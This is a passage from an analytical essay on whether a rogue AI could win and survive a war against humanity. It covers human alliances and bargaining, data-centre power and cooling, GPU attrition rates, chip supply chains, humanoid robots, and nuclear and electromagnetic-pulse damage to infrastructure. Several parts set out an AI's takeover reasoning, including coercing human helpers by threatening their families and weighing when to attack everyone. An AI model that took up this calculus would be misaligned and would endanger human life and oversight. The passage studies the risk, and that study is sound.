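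The losing government could respond by bombing the data centre or by finding an AI of its own. Finding its own AI might be a mistake if both sides were running copies of the same system, because the copies might share a goal and cooperate against their users. If the systems were different and had different goals, people might be able to play them off against each other. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists the emergence of competing AIs as one of the assumptions behind such historical comparisons that may not hold. The strategy can also end badly, as it did for Manco, who was murdered by Spaniards he had sheltered.

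### Why the alliances might not last

An AI's helpers would have to believe that it would keep its promises after it no longer needed their help. The philosopher Goldstein examines this problem for humanity as a whole in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would always prefer some division to a fight. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep to the deal.

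Suppose an AI and a nearby town both want the output of a power station. A fight would permanently destroy 20% of the output, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. If they fight, the AI can expect 24% of the original output (0.3 × 0.8) and the town 56% (0.7 × 0.8). Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose that by next year the AI will have built enough drones to raise its chance of winning to 90%. The town could then expect only 8% of a year's output from a fight, and the AI could push the town's share down to about that level. If the town fights now, it can expect 56% in each of the two years, a total of 112% of one year's output. If it makes a deal, it could end up with only 108%, even if the AI lets it have everything this year. So the town does better to attack at once, although both sides would be better off with a fair agreement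 that lasted. Goldstein thinks such shifts in power are especially likely between people and AIs because AI systems improve quickly and sometimes suddenly.

Hunger can make the deal more attractive than fighting. If people in the town care half as much about next year as about this one, because many of them expect to be dead by then, fighting now is worth 84% and the deal is worth 104%. Desperate people may accept an alliance with an AI even if they know it will turn against them. The longer survivors can feed themselves, the harder it is for an AI to recruit them.

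The town also has to guess the AI's chances of winning. Goldstein argues that people would find it unusually hard to judge an AI's strength, and that both sides would have reasons to bluff. After a war, the town might not be able to find out whether the AI had a thousand drones or none, or whether it had kept its promises to a neighboring town. A reputation for keeping promises would help the AI gain allies, but only where news could still travel.

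The conquistadors' record would not reassure survivors who were considering an alliance with the AI. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the native allies who had helped them take the Aztec capital, although the Tlaxcalans, their most important partners, kept a favoured position. Many survivors would know this history, and some might refuse to deal with the AI because they blamed it for the war. But the Cañari may have gained something by siding with Spain, even if Spain went on to rule them, because the alternative was Atahualpa's rule.

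People who guarded and repaired an AI's machines could switch it off, which would give them an advantage that Pizarro's allies lacked. An electrician with a key to the generator room could demand more food each month, or sell the key to the AI's opponents. The AI could watch its helpers, keep them apart and threaten their families, but it would still need some of them near equipment that they could wreck in minutes. They would lose their advantage as soon as the AI could replace them, so they would have a reason to keep the repairs difficult.

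## What an AI needs from people and industry to keep running

An AI's need for human repair crews also bears on premise 3, that its means would survive a war better than governments would. To test this premise, we first need to know what else an AI gets from people in peacetime, because a war could take any of it away.

The idea of a self-sufficient AI, which could go on multiplying indefinitely without any humans, comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The definition in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain the AIs, so knowledge alone does not meet it. An AI that knew how to do every job in a power station but still relied on people for the manual work might lose power before it could build enough robots to replace them.

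Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that today's AI clearly lacks the abilities it would need to be self-sufficient. But she thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. This is partly because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to hand work over to AIs as fast as they can once AIs can do it, since this would be quicker and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

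In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she grades the automation of an industry by what would happen if all the people left. Farm output would fall to zero, however good the tractors are. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can keep it producing something, even if output collapses. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. The first self-sufficient AI would be much closer to adequacy than to supremacy, so it could survive everyone's death but might take a long time to recover.

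An AI that came out of a war today would be far below even that level. It would depend on supplies that last anywhere from minutes (cooling) to years (chips).

### Electricity and cooling

A data centre that loses grid power usually runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough for one to three days. After that they need deliveries. A site that draws 100 megawatts burns roughly 600,000 litres of diesel a day, or about twenty road tankers. Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines instead, but people still have to keep the gas flowing. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts disabled gas wells and processing plants, which left power stations even shorter of fuel.

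An AI could make its generator fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. If the site's power use fell in proportion, a 48-hour supply at full load would last 20 days at a tenth of that load. The gain would be smaller in practice, because pumps and network equipment draw power however few chips are running. Generators also need new oil and filters every few hundred hours, so somebody would have to service them at about the time the fuel ran out.

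Cooling can fail even when the power is on. On 19 July 2022, the hottest day ever recorded in Britain, cooling systems broke down at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and both companies shut down machines to protect them. The servers that run AI today produce much more heat, and many would overheat within minutes if coolant stopped flowing. They normally switch themselves off before the heat destroys them, so a cooling failure does not disable an AI permanently, but the AI stays off until someone repairs the cooling system.

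### Routine repairs

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which need regular attention. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two and a half years of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day. Many of the serious errors required resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. One recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

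An AI with administrator access could do much of this work itself. It could watch the logs continuously and restart servers remotely, perhaps better than human staff do. But Delta's engineers also have to physically replace GPUs that keep failing, which the AI could not do.

The equipment around the chips may be a bigger problem. Delta had eight system-wide outages in the period. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from GPU errors. An AI could therefore lose the use of a thousand working GPUs if nobody replaced a failed network switch.

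Operators already keep some spare capacity. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra hardware to cope with GPU failures, and Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says that companies can end up buying 10% to 20% extra. An AI that had lost most of its users, or had given up training new models, would have much more spare capacity. It could leave dead machines unrepaired and move their work to others. That would help with scattered failures inside a building, but not if the building's only transformer burned out.

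### How fast the chips would fail

Without new chips, the stock can only shrink. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is

(1 − f)^t.

At 9% a year, about half are left after seven years. At 20% a year, about half are left after three.

| Yearly loss | Closest evidence | Left after 3 years | Left after 7 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
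| 4% | Failures on the Titan supercomputer | 88% | 75% | 66% |
| 9% | Meta's training of Llama 3 | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| 16% | Epoch AI's illustrative failure rate | 59% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | No direct measurement | 51% | 21% | 11% |

The 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Lockwood lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and their memory another 72. TrendForce reports that these GPU and memory failures amount to a failure rate of about 9% a year, or 27% over three years. The 27% is three times the yearly rate, and compounding would give about 25%. Some of the GPUs that failed may have worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent loss could be well below 9%.

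Nobody seems to have measured a rate of 20%. The nearest figure is in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, which considers a GPU that fails on average once every 50,000 hours. That is about 16% a year if failures occur at random. Epoch AI used the number to illustrate how failures interrupt large training runs, and did not count broken chips.

The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 of its GPUs, or about 22%. The failures were of two types that can lead to a GPU's replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Spread evenly over six years, this is about 4% a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because some GPUs were in the machine for less than six years.

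A much more pessimistic claim, that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years, comes from someone described as an AI architect at Google, whose identity Tom's Hardware could not verify. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post, which apparently quoted a paid interview. He points out that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began selling in 2020. These are companies' statements about their own equipment, but they are better evidence than an anonymous guess.

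Goedecke also shows that GPUs last longer when they are kept cooler. In the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets, more than 95% of GPUs lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions in that part still worked, compared with just over 60% in the warmest. Those figures equate to annual losses of under 2% and about 8%. According to the source quoted by Tom's Hardware, running GPUs less intensively also makes them last longer, but cloud companies rarely do so because they want a quick return on the purchase.

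An AI cut off from new chips would have good reason to keep its machines cool and lightly used. It would also keep chips that a company would throw away. Titan's owners, for example, shut it down because a newer machine did more work for the money. A well-kept stock of chips would therefore probably shrink by 4% to 9% a year, and perhaps less at first. The formula assumes a constant rate, so it will overestimate how many chips still work once they begin to wear out with age. The fans, pumps and power supplies around them may wear out sooner.

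How long the AI lasts depends even more on how few chips it needs. Suppose it starts with 100,000 and can still run a useful copy of itself on 1,000. At a loss of 9% a year, it would take about 49 years to fall that far, and even at 20% it would take about 21. Few of today's chips would last that long, but such an AI could still keep running for many years despite a shortage of new ones. The shortage would end its growth much sooner, since each chip that failed would reduce its computing power.

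### Chip factories and their suppliers

An AI would need new chips to grow or to last indefinitely, and very few companies can make them. By the usual estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-speed memory that goes with them. The most advanced factories print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that can do this. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

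The factories depend on suppliers of pure silicon, gases, chemicals and machine tools, and those suppliers depend on mines. Much of the quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Flooding after Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in autumn 2024. Chip production continued because companies had stocks and the mines soon reopened. So the loss of a mine might not affect an AI for years, but by then the people who knew how to run the mine might be gone.

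Much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in workers' heads. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for instance, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this would hold back an AI. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

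Cotra's reply holds only if the training happens before the people disappear. She says AI companies are already asking TSMC for more chips than it can easily make, so there is a financial incentive to automate its factories. Lee suspects that companies have already automated most of the routine tasks and that the remaining work is dealing with unusual faults. If he is right, an AI that lost its human chipmakers soon would have to rely on textbooks because it would have had very little practice.

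An AI with plenty of time might build simpler factories. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits without ASML's machines, but so slowly that chipmakers use them mainly to make the templates for other machines. A company could not sell chips made this way at a competitive price, but an AI with no competitors could accept the low output. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and machinery to make the rest of the chip.

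### How many people an AI needs

Complete self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and an AI could be very dangerous without meeting it. Cotra says weaker milestones will probably be more useful for policy. She proposes measuring how many people an AI population needs and how much specialist skill those people must have.

In one scenario, an AI runs a whole society, and people wearing cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work it tells them to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do most of the work and that the remaining jobs might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks they would need many more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs that need a person are scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needs a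 mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robot gets stuck.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. Neither has counted them, and Cotra says she would like someone to map which jobs in the chain people still do.

The number of people an AI needs determines what kind of human support it would need after a war. An AI that needs a few thousand people could hire or threaten the inhabitants of one town, but one that needs tens of millions would need ports, money, food supplies and some kind of law across several continents. At present, governments provide or protect all of these, so this AI would depend on the same states that the war is supposed to remove. It could change sides or pretend to obey, but it could not easily operate without them.

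Lee's estimate is for a civilisation that keeps producing everything it uses. An AI that wanted only to keep existing machines going for ten years would need far fewer people. A crew of a few hundred might run one data centre and a nearby power station, using spare parts from abandoned buildings. Someone would have to supply the crew with food, and how long they could continue would depend on which equipment broke first.

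### Robots in late 2026

Robots could reduce the number of people an AI needs, and the number of robots is growing quickly. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 in all of 2025, about four fifths of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

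The exact number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a higher claim from the head of another industry body. By any of these counts, production is rising very fast.

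Most humanoid robots do not do the kind of work that keeps a data centre running. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve or guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops, and says that factory and warehouse projects are still mostly trials. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* cites an estimate by the head of LinkerBot, which makes robotic hands, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 did real work. It also describes one of the better trials, in which eight robots worked beside a tablet factory's production line around the clock for six days, moving and sorting devices to within a millimetre.

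American companies are at a similar stage. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot on a production line in California, and Elon Musk hopes to reach 20,000 a week in late 2027. But La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Tesla will keep this year's robots in-house for testing, and that Musk called reliability a central obstacle. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) reports that he also acknowledges the robots struggle to complete varied tasks on their own.

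Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without new hardware. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says AIs will probably be better than the best human experts at all computer work in the early 2030s. She thinks they could then automate the physical work of making more AIs within perhaps a year or two, at first by directing human workers to build robots.

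Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too, especially their hands and durability. The roboticist Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that present designs will not become as skilled with their hands as humans, however much companies spend on training them. Part of the difficulty is that robots lack the very rich sense of touch that human hands have. Other researchers disagree, including Chris Paxton, quoted in Deccan Herald. In the Asterisk debate, interviewer Clara Collier mentions that other sensors might make up for the missing touch, as radar and lidar help self-driving cars.

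Frequent breakdowns also create work for other robots. Suppose that each robot works for seven days before it fails, and that another robot needs two days to repair it. The fleet then spends about 29% of its working time on its own repairs. If each repair took seven days, the robots could do nothing else. Repairs would also use up spare motors and gears, so the fleet would need a factory that could make them. Lee accepts that frequent breakdowns would matter less if an AI needed only a thousand robots, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

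Robots, like chips, depend on world trade. Xataka cites a McKinsey estimate that China controls up to 90% of the permanent magnets used in the rotary motors of robot joints. It also reports that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost almost three times as much without Chinese parts. An AI with robots in Texas might be unable to replace their joints if trade with China stopped.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are therefore some evidence for Cotra's view. Bank of America's research institute expects shipments to reach 10 million a year by 2035, which would mean growth of about 86% a year from 2025. But Lee also said he would watch the robots' cost, abilities and ease of repair. So far there is little public evidence that these robots can work for months without human help, and none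 that they can run a power station or a chip factory.

### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

Jeffrey Heninger argues in a post for AI Impacts that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably destroy itself too. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict. The AI would depend on people to run the power plants and make spare parts, and he says that GPUs last only about five to seven years.

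Heninger argues that even a very intelligent AI would have to try all these jobs before it could be confident of doing them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice secret disloyalty. An AI might instead persuade or force the necessary experts to help until it had learned their skills, but he thinks this would be much harder than winning over a smaller group, because the experts are spread across many countries and companies. His argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because it must survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might kill everyone and itself, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

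*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar conclusion by describing an AI that takes over one country, builds robots and chip factories there, and only then attacks everyone else. The essay's rough guess is that this construction might take about a year. It calls chip factories the main difficulty and notes that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this period. A year looks very optimistic for an AI that starts with today's robots, since even experienced workers usually take several years to build a chip factory.

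There are two good replies to Heninger. First, an AI needs only a reasonable expectation of building a chip factory before its chips run out, not a working factory on the day people die. Second, it has to weigh the danger of acting too early against the danger of waiting. If it gives itself a 30% chance of rebuilding after everyone is dead and a 10% chance of avoiding shutdown if it waits, attacking is the better gamble, although it will probably fail. If it has a 60% chance of quietly becoming self-sufficient while people look after it, waiting is better. Heninger's argument is strong for an AI that nobody suspects, but weaker for one that expects people to shut it down or build a rival soon.

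A small number of surviving chips might also be enough for an AI to start again. A thousand GPUs that draw 700 watts each would need about 1.4 megawatts, if the rest of the servers and the cooling use as much power as the GPUs. Solar panels produce perhaps a fifth of their rated output on average, so about 7 megawatts of panels and a large set of batteries could supply them. Panels often last 30 years. In principle, a few robots could collect more chips, panels and motors from empty buildings and use them to build more robots.

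That scenario assumes robots that can do the work of a good electrician and mechanic. Even connecting the solar panels may take skill, because many solar systems shut down automatically when the grid fails and somebody has to rewire them. The robots would also have to build copies of themselves from scrap before they wore out. No publicly known robot could do all this as of late 2026. If such robots existed, the attrition calculation suggests the AI would have decades, rather than months, to learn to make chips.

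The third reply is that more electricity would be left for data centres once other users were gone. Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity, so a small share of existing power stations could supply all of them. But a grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and if most of the demand suddenly disappeared, many power stations would disconnect to protect themselves. Coal and gas plants would also need fuel. An AI whose data centre was next to a hydroelectric dam would have a much better chance, since the water would keep flowing and the AI might control the turbines remotely until something broke.

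A reader of Heninger's post objected that he had missed partial solutions because he had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. The criticism is fair, and the replies make it doubtful that killing everyone would always destroy the AI too. But the solutions in those replies all require preparation or capable robots. For an AI with neither, the first few weeks would be the hardest, because electricity and cooling would fail long before the chips did.

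A war that killed millions of people would still leave most of the world's workers alive, so the AI would not have to do everything itself. Survivors might keep a power station running for their own sake, and the AI could use some of its output. The survivors' machines might also keep the AI running but leave it weak. If it had to shrink from 100,000 chips to 1,000, it would have about 1% of its former computing power for planning, watching people and controlling drones. In the formula R = H / A, its capacity to withstand containment would also fall, and survivors who could not have stopped the AI at its full size might be able to stop what was left.

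## What a limited nuclear war would do to power, chips and trade

Premise 3 is that an AI's chips, electricity and network links would survive a great-power war better than governments would. Most large data centres are far from missile fields and command bunkers, which makes the premise look plausible. But they depend on a grid that a nuclear explosion in space could disrupt across several states, on diesel delivered by road, and on parts from factories abroad. In 2026, a state at war also began attacking data centres directly.

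### Military targets and data centres on the map

The United States keeps its silo-based missiles on the plains of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. The largest AI data centres are mostly further south and east. Epoch AI, which estimates their size from satellite images and permits, lists the five biggest in Indiana, Ohio, Memphis, Atlanta and Abilene, Texas. They have about 28% of the capacity of the 99 sites it covers.

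A rogue AI that rented its computing power would also use ordinary cloud data centres, which are concentrated around Washington and Beijing. Northern Virginia has 11% of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones of companies such as Amazon and Google, and Beijing has 6%, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate reported in *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). Loudoun County, west of Washington, has about 250 data centres, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. New building is spreading elsewhere, above all to Texas, where hyperscale capacity grew by 71% in a year against 36% worldwide, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*. But Northern Virginia's data centre market also grew by 37% in a year, according to CBRE's *Northern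 Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026), so the region is not losing importance very fast.

Ashburn, at the centre of the Virginia data-centre cluster, is about 40 kilometres from the Pentagon. Mount Weather, a mountain bunker where senior officials would shelter, is about 35 kilometres away on the other side. An 800-kiloton warhead that explodes in the air destroys most ordinary houses within roughly 7 kilometres and breaks windows out to about 20. Attacks on both places would therefore leave Ashburn's data centres standing. But destroying the bunker would take a ground explosion, as destroying a missile silo would, and the prevailing west wind would carry the fallout over Ashburn.

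| Likely target | Data centres near it or downwind | Main danger to them |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon and Mount Weather | The Loudoun County cluster | Fallout; loss of staff and grid power |
| Offutt Air Force Base, home of US Strategic Command | Google and Meta sites near Omaha, within about 20 km | Light blast damage; fallout |
| Dyess Air Force Base, Texas | OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, about 10 km away | Blast damage to outdoor equipment |
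| US silo fields | Some at Cheyenne, Wyoming; many more downwind in Nebraska and Iowa | Fallout |
| Command centres in and around Beijing | Beijing's 6% of world hyperscale capacity | Blast and fire; loss of staff |
| China's silo field near Ordos | Huawei's AI data centre near Hohhot, about 300 km east | Fallout |

An enemy might not target Dyess today, because its bombers carry only conventional weapons, but the US Air Force plans to base the nuclear-capable B-21 there.

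China's data centres are much harder to map. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an atlas based on Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centres in China in 2023. That was a year into Eastern Data, Western Computing, a state programme that moves computing away from Beijing and the coastal ports to the dry interior, where land and electricity are cheaper. But the missile silo fields are in the interior too. The Huawei site near Hohhot has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Fallout blowing from the Ordos silos towards Beijing could pass over the site.

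Fallout does little harm to servers, which tolerate far more radiation than people do, but it keeps people indoors, including the drivers who deliver diesel. Its intensity drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is around 1% of its one-hour level. Drivers could then make short trips at some risk, but by then many data centres without grid power would have run out of diesel. Fallout and a blackout together could therefore shut down a data centre without damaging it.

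### Data centres as targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that analysts believe these were the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any war. An Iranian news agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because of its possible role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US armed forces run some of their computing on AWS, including an AI model used for intelligence.

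AWS divides each region into zones, or separate groups of buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup plans failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes heavy structural, fire and water damage. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed. Five months later AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company expects to say more about Bahrain in early 2027, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026).

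Most of the customers lost little, because they copied their data to other regions or restored it from backups. An AI with copies on several continents could do the same, and would lose only the machines. But a few drones caused damage that one of the world's richest companies could not repair in half a year. Data centres have cooling units and generators in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

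The attacks weaken the assumption that a strike on military targets would leave an AI's buildings alone. Once an army relies on a commercial data centre to choose targets, its enemy has a military reason to destroy it. An AI that made itself useful to officers might gain guards and fuel, but it would also make its site a more valuable target. The Emirates are considering spreading out their planned AI data centres and putting parts of them underground. If other countries copy them, a future AI would be safer from missiles than today's systems.

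### What an explosion in space does on the ground

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth harms few people directly but produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off a burst of radio energy. The explosion also distorts the magnetic field itself. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, separates the pulse into three parts:

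- E1 reaches full strength within a few billionths of a second, at up to 50,000 volts per metre at the worst point on the ground, and can damage electronics.
- E2 is about 500 times weaker, resembles the effect of nearby lightning, and should not harm the transmission grid.
- E3 is a slow pulse of tens of volts per kilometre, similar to a severe solar storm, and affects long power lines.

Wires pick up E1 as an aerial picks up a broadcast. At full strength, a conductor one centimetre long receives 500 volts,

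50,000 × 0.01 = 500,

which Vermeer says could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. E3 is far too weak to affect a short wire. But in a field of 35 volts per kilometre, the strength that Horton's institute used, a 200-kilometre line running in the direction of the field receives 7,000 volts. This pushes a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current. Their iron cores saturate and heat up, and the voltage of the surrounding grid may collapse.

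The few high-altitude nuclear tests took place before modern electronics. In July 1962 an American weapon exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific and put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan that October damaged a long telephone line and reportedly started a fire in a power station. Radiation from the American test also ruined several satellites. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* stresses this danger because armed forces now depend on satellites for communication and navigation.

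People often say that one bomb could black out the United States. There is some basis for this, because an explosion 125 miles up spreads E1 over about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Most of that area, however, receives a weak pulse. For the highest field strengths on the ground, Vermeer explains, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up, and even then only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than 75% of the peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

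0.10 × 150,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 150.

The attacker would also have to wait between explosions for the ionised air to recover, and nobody knows how long that would take. Attacking known data centres would require far fewer weapons than attacking whole countries.

### Whether servers and grids would survive the pulse

Buildings block much of E1. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, so a centimetre of conductor inside would receive 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete give less protection. Many data centres are large, nearly windowless buildings, which suggests that much of the equipment inside would survive. Vermeer still considers the total damage highly uncertain, and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real HEMP.

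Laboratory tests by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) support the idea that walls help, but equipment exposed to a pulse through the air also proved tougher than expected. Cables were a greater weakness than expected, because models showed that they would pick up higher voltages and tests showed that surges sent through them broke equipment at lower voltages. A data centre would therefore be most vulnerable where copper cables enter it from the grid, the generators and the outdoor cooling units. Its network links are mostly optical fibre, which does not conduct the pulse.

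In 2019, after a three-year study that focused on the transmission grid, the institute concluded that E1 could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines, or about 15% if the pulse was severe. Relays detect faults and disconnect lines before they burn out. E3 could black out several states, but the institute did not expect it to wreck large transformers on a wide scale, and it rejected the idea of a national blackout lasting for years.

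The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argues that a government that relied on these conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. The task force brought together nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America’s Electric Grid* (2019). EPRI has a financial interest in the question, because its members might have to pay for stricter protection. Those members account for about 90% of US electricity, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate. However, EPRI worked with several national weapons laboratories and published its test results.

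The limits the institute states matter more to an AI than who paid for the study. The institute did not examine power stations, local distribution lines or customers' equipment, which includes everything in a data centre. It also said that gas, water and telephone networks needed further study. Horton expects the grid to recover as it has from past blackouts only "if E1 hardening measures are employed". *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) still describes HEMP as able to disrupt large grids severely, and proposes steps that control-room software could take to limit the damage. The institute's study gives good reason to doubt that a blackout would last years, but little reason to expect a particular data centre to have power the following week.

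### Vermeer's condition in reverse

Vermeer examined HEMP because a government might use it against a rogue AI as a last resort. He says the attack must harm the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harms people's ability to respond, a condition that also applies to an AI deciding whether to provoke a war. If the rogue AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, a HEMP would be "extremely counterproductive", because people would have destroyed the computers, telephones and power lines they needed to fight it.

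In the earlier notation, the government needs a, the share that the AI loses, to be larger than h, the share that humanity loses. An AI that provokes a war needs h to be larger than a. The same explosions cannot meet both conditions, but neither side could be confident beforehand which one they would meet. An AI could study the circuit diagrams of every data centre in Texas and still not know how many chillers would restart after a HEMP. This uncertainty makes HEMP a poor weapon for the US government, and it also makes a war that includes HEMP a poor gamble for an AI.

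The AI does have one advantage here, because it can store copies of its weights on unplugged disks in many buildings at little cost, whereas a city cannot keep a spare water system. But a stored copy can't run until a person or machine connects it to working hardware.

HEMP would also damage different parts of a state than a decapitation strike would. Armed forces have long shielded the links through which leaders command nuclear weapons, but most police forces and telephone companies have not protected theirs. After a HEMP, a president might still be able to reach bomber crews even if a sheriff could not reach the deputies. An attacker who wanted to cripple a government at every level would have to combine HEMP with strikes on command centres, and that combination would also do the most damage to the AI's power supply.

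### Ukraine's grid and the wait for transformers

Power grids recover quickly when no major equipment is damaged. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, engineers restored most of the supply within two days. Replacing destroyed transformers can take much longer. Factories make the largest ones to order, and American buyers have recently waited two to four years for delivery. Utilities keep some spares, but a spare has to match the voltage of the site. The largest also weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving one may require a special railway wagon and an undamaged bridge.

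Ukraine is the best modern evidence of what a war does to a power grid. Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on the country's power system in October 2022. On 23 November one attack blacked out most of the country and forced every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control to disconnect. Engineers reconnected them within days. By the following spring, according to the UN Development Programme, Russia had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory. In 2024 Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in a few months, roughly half its peak demand the previous winter. People in many cities had electricity for only part of the day.

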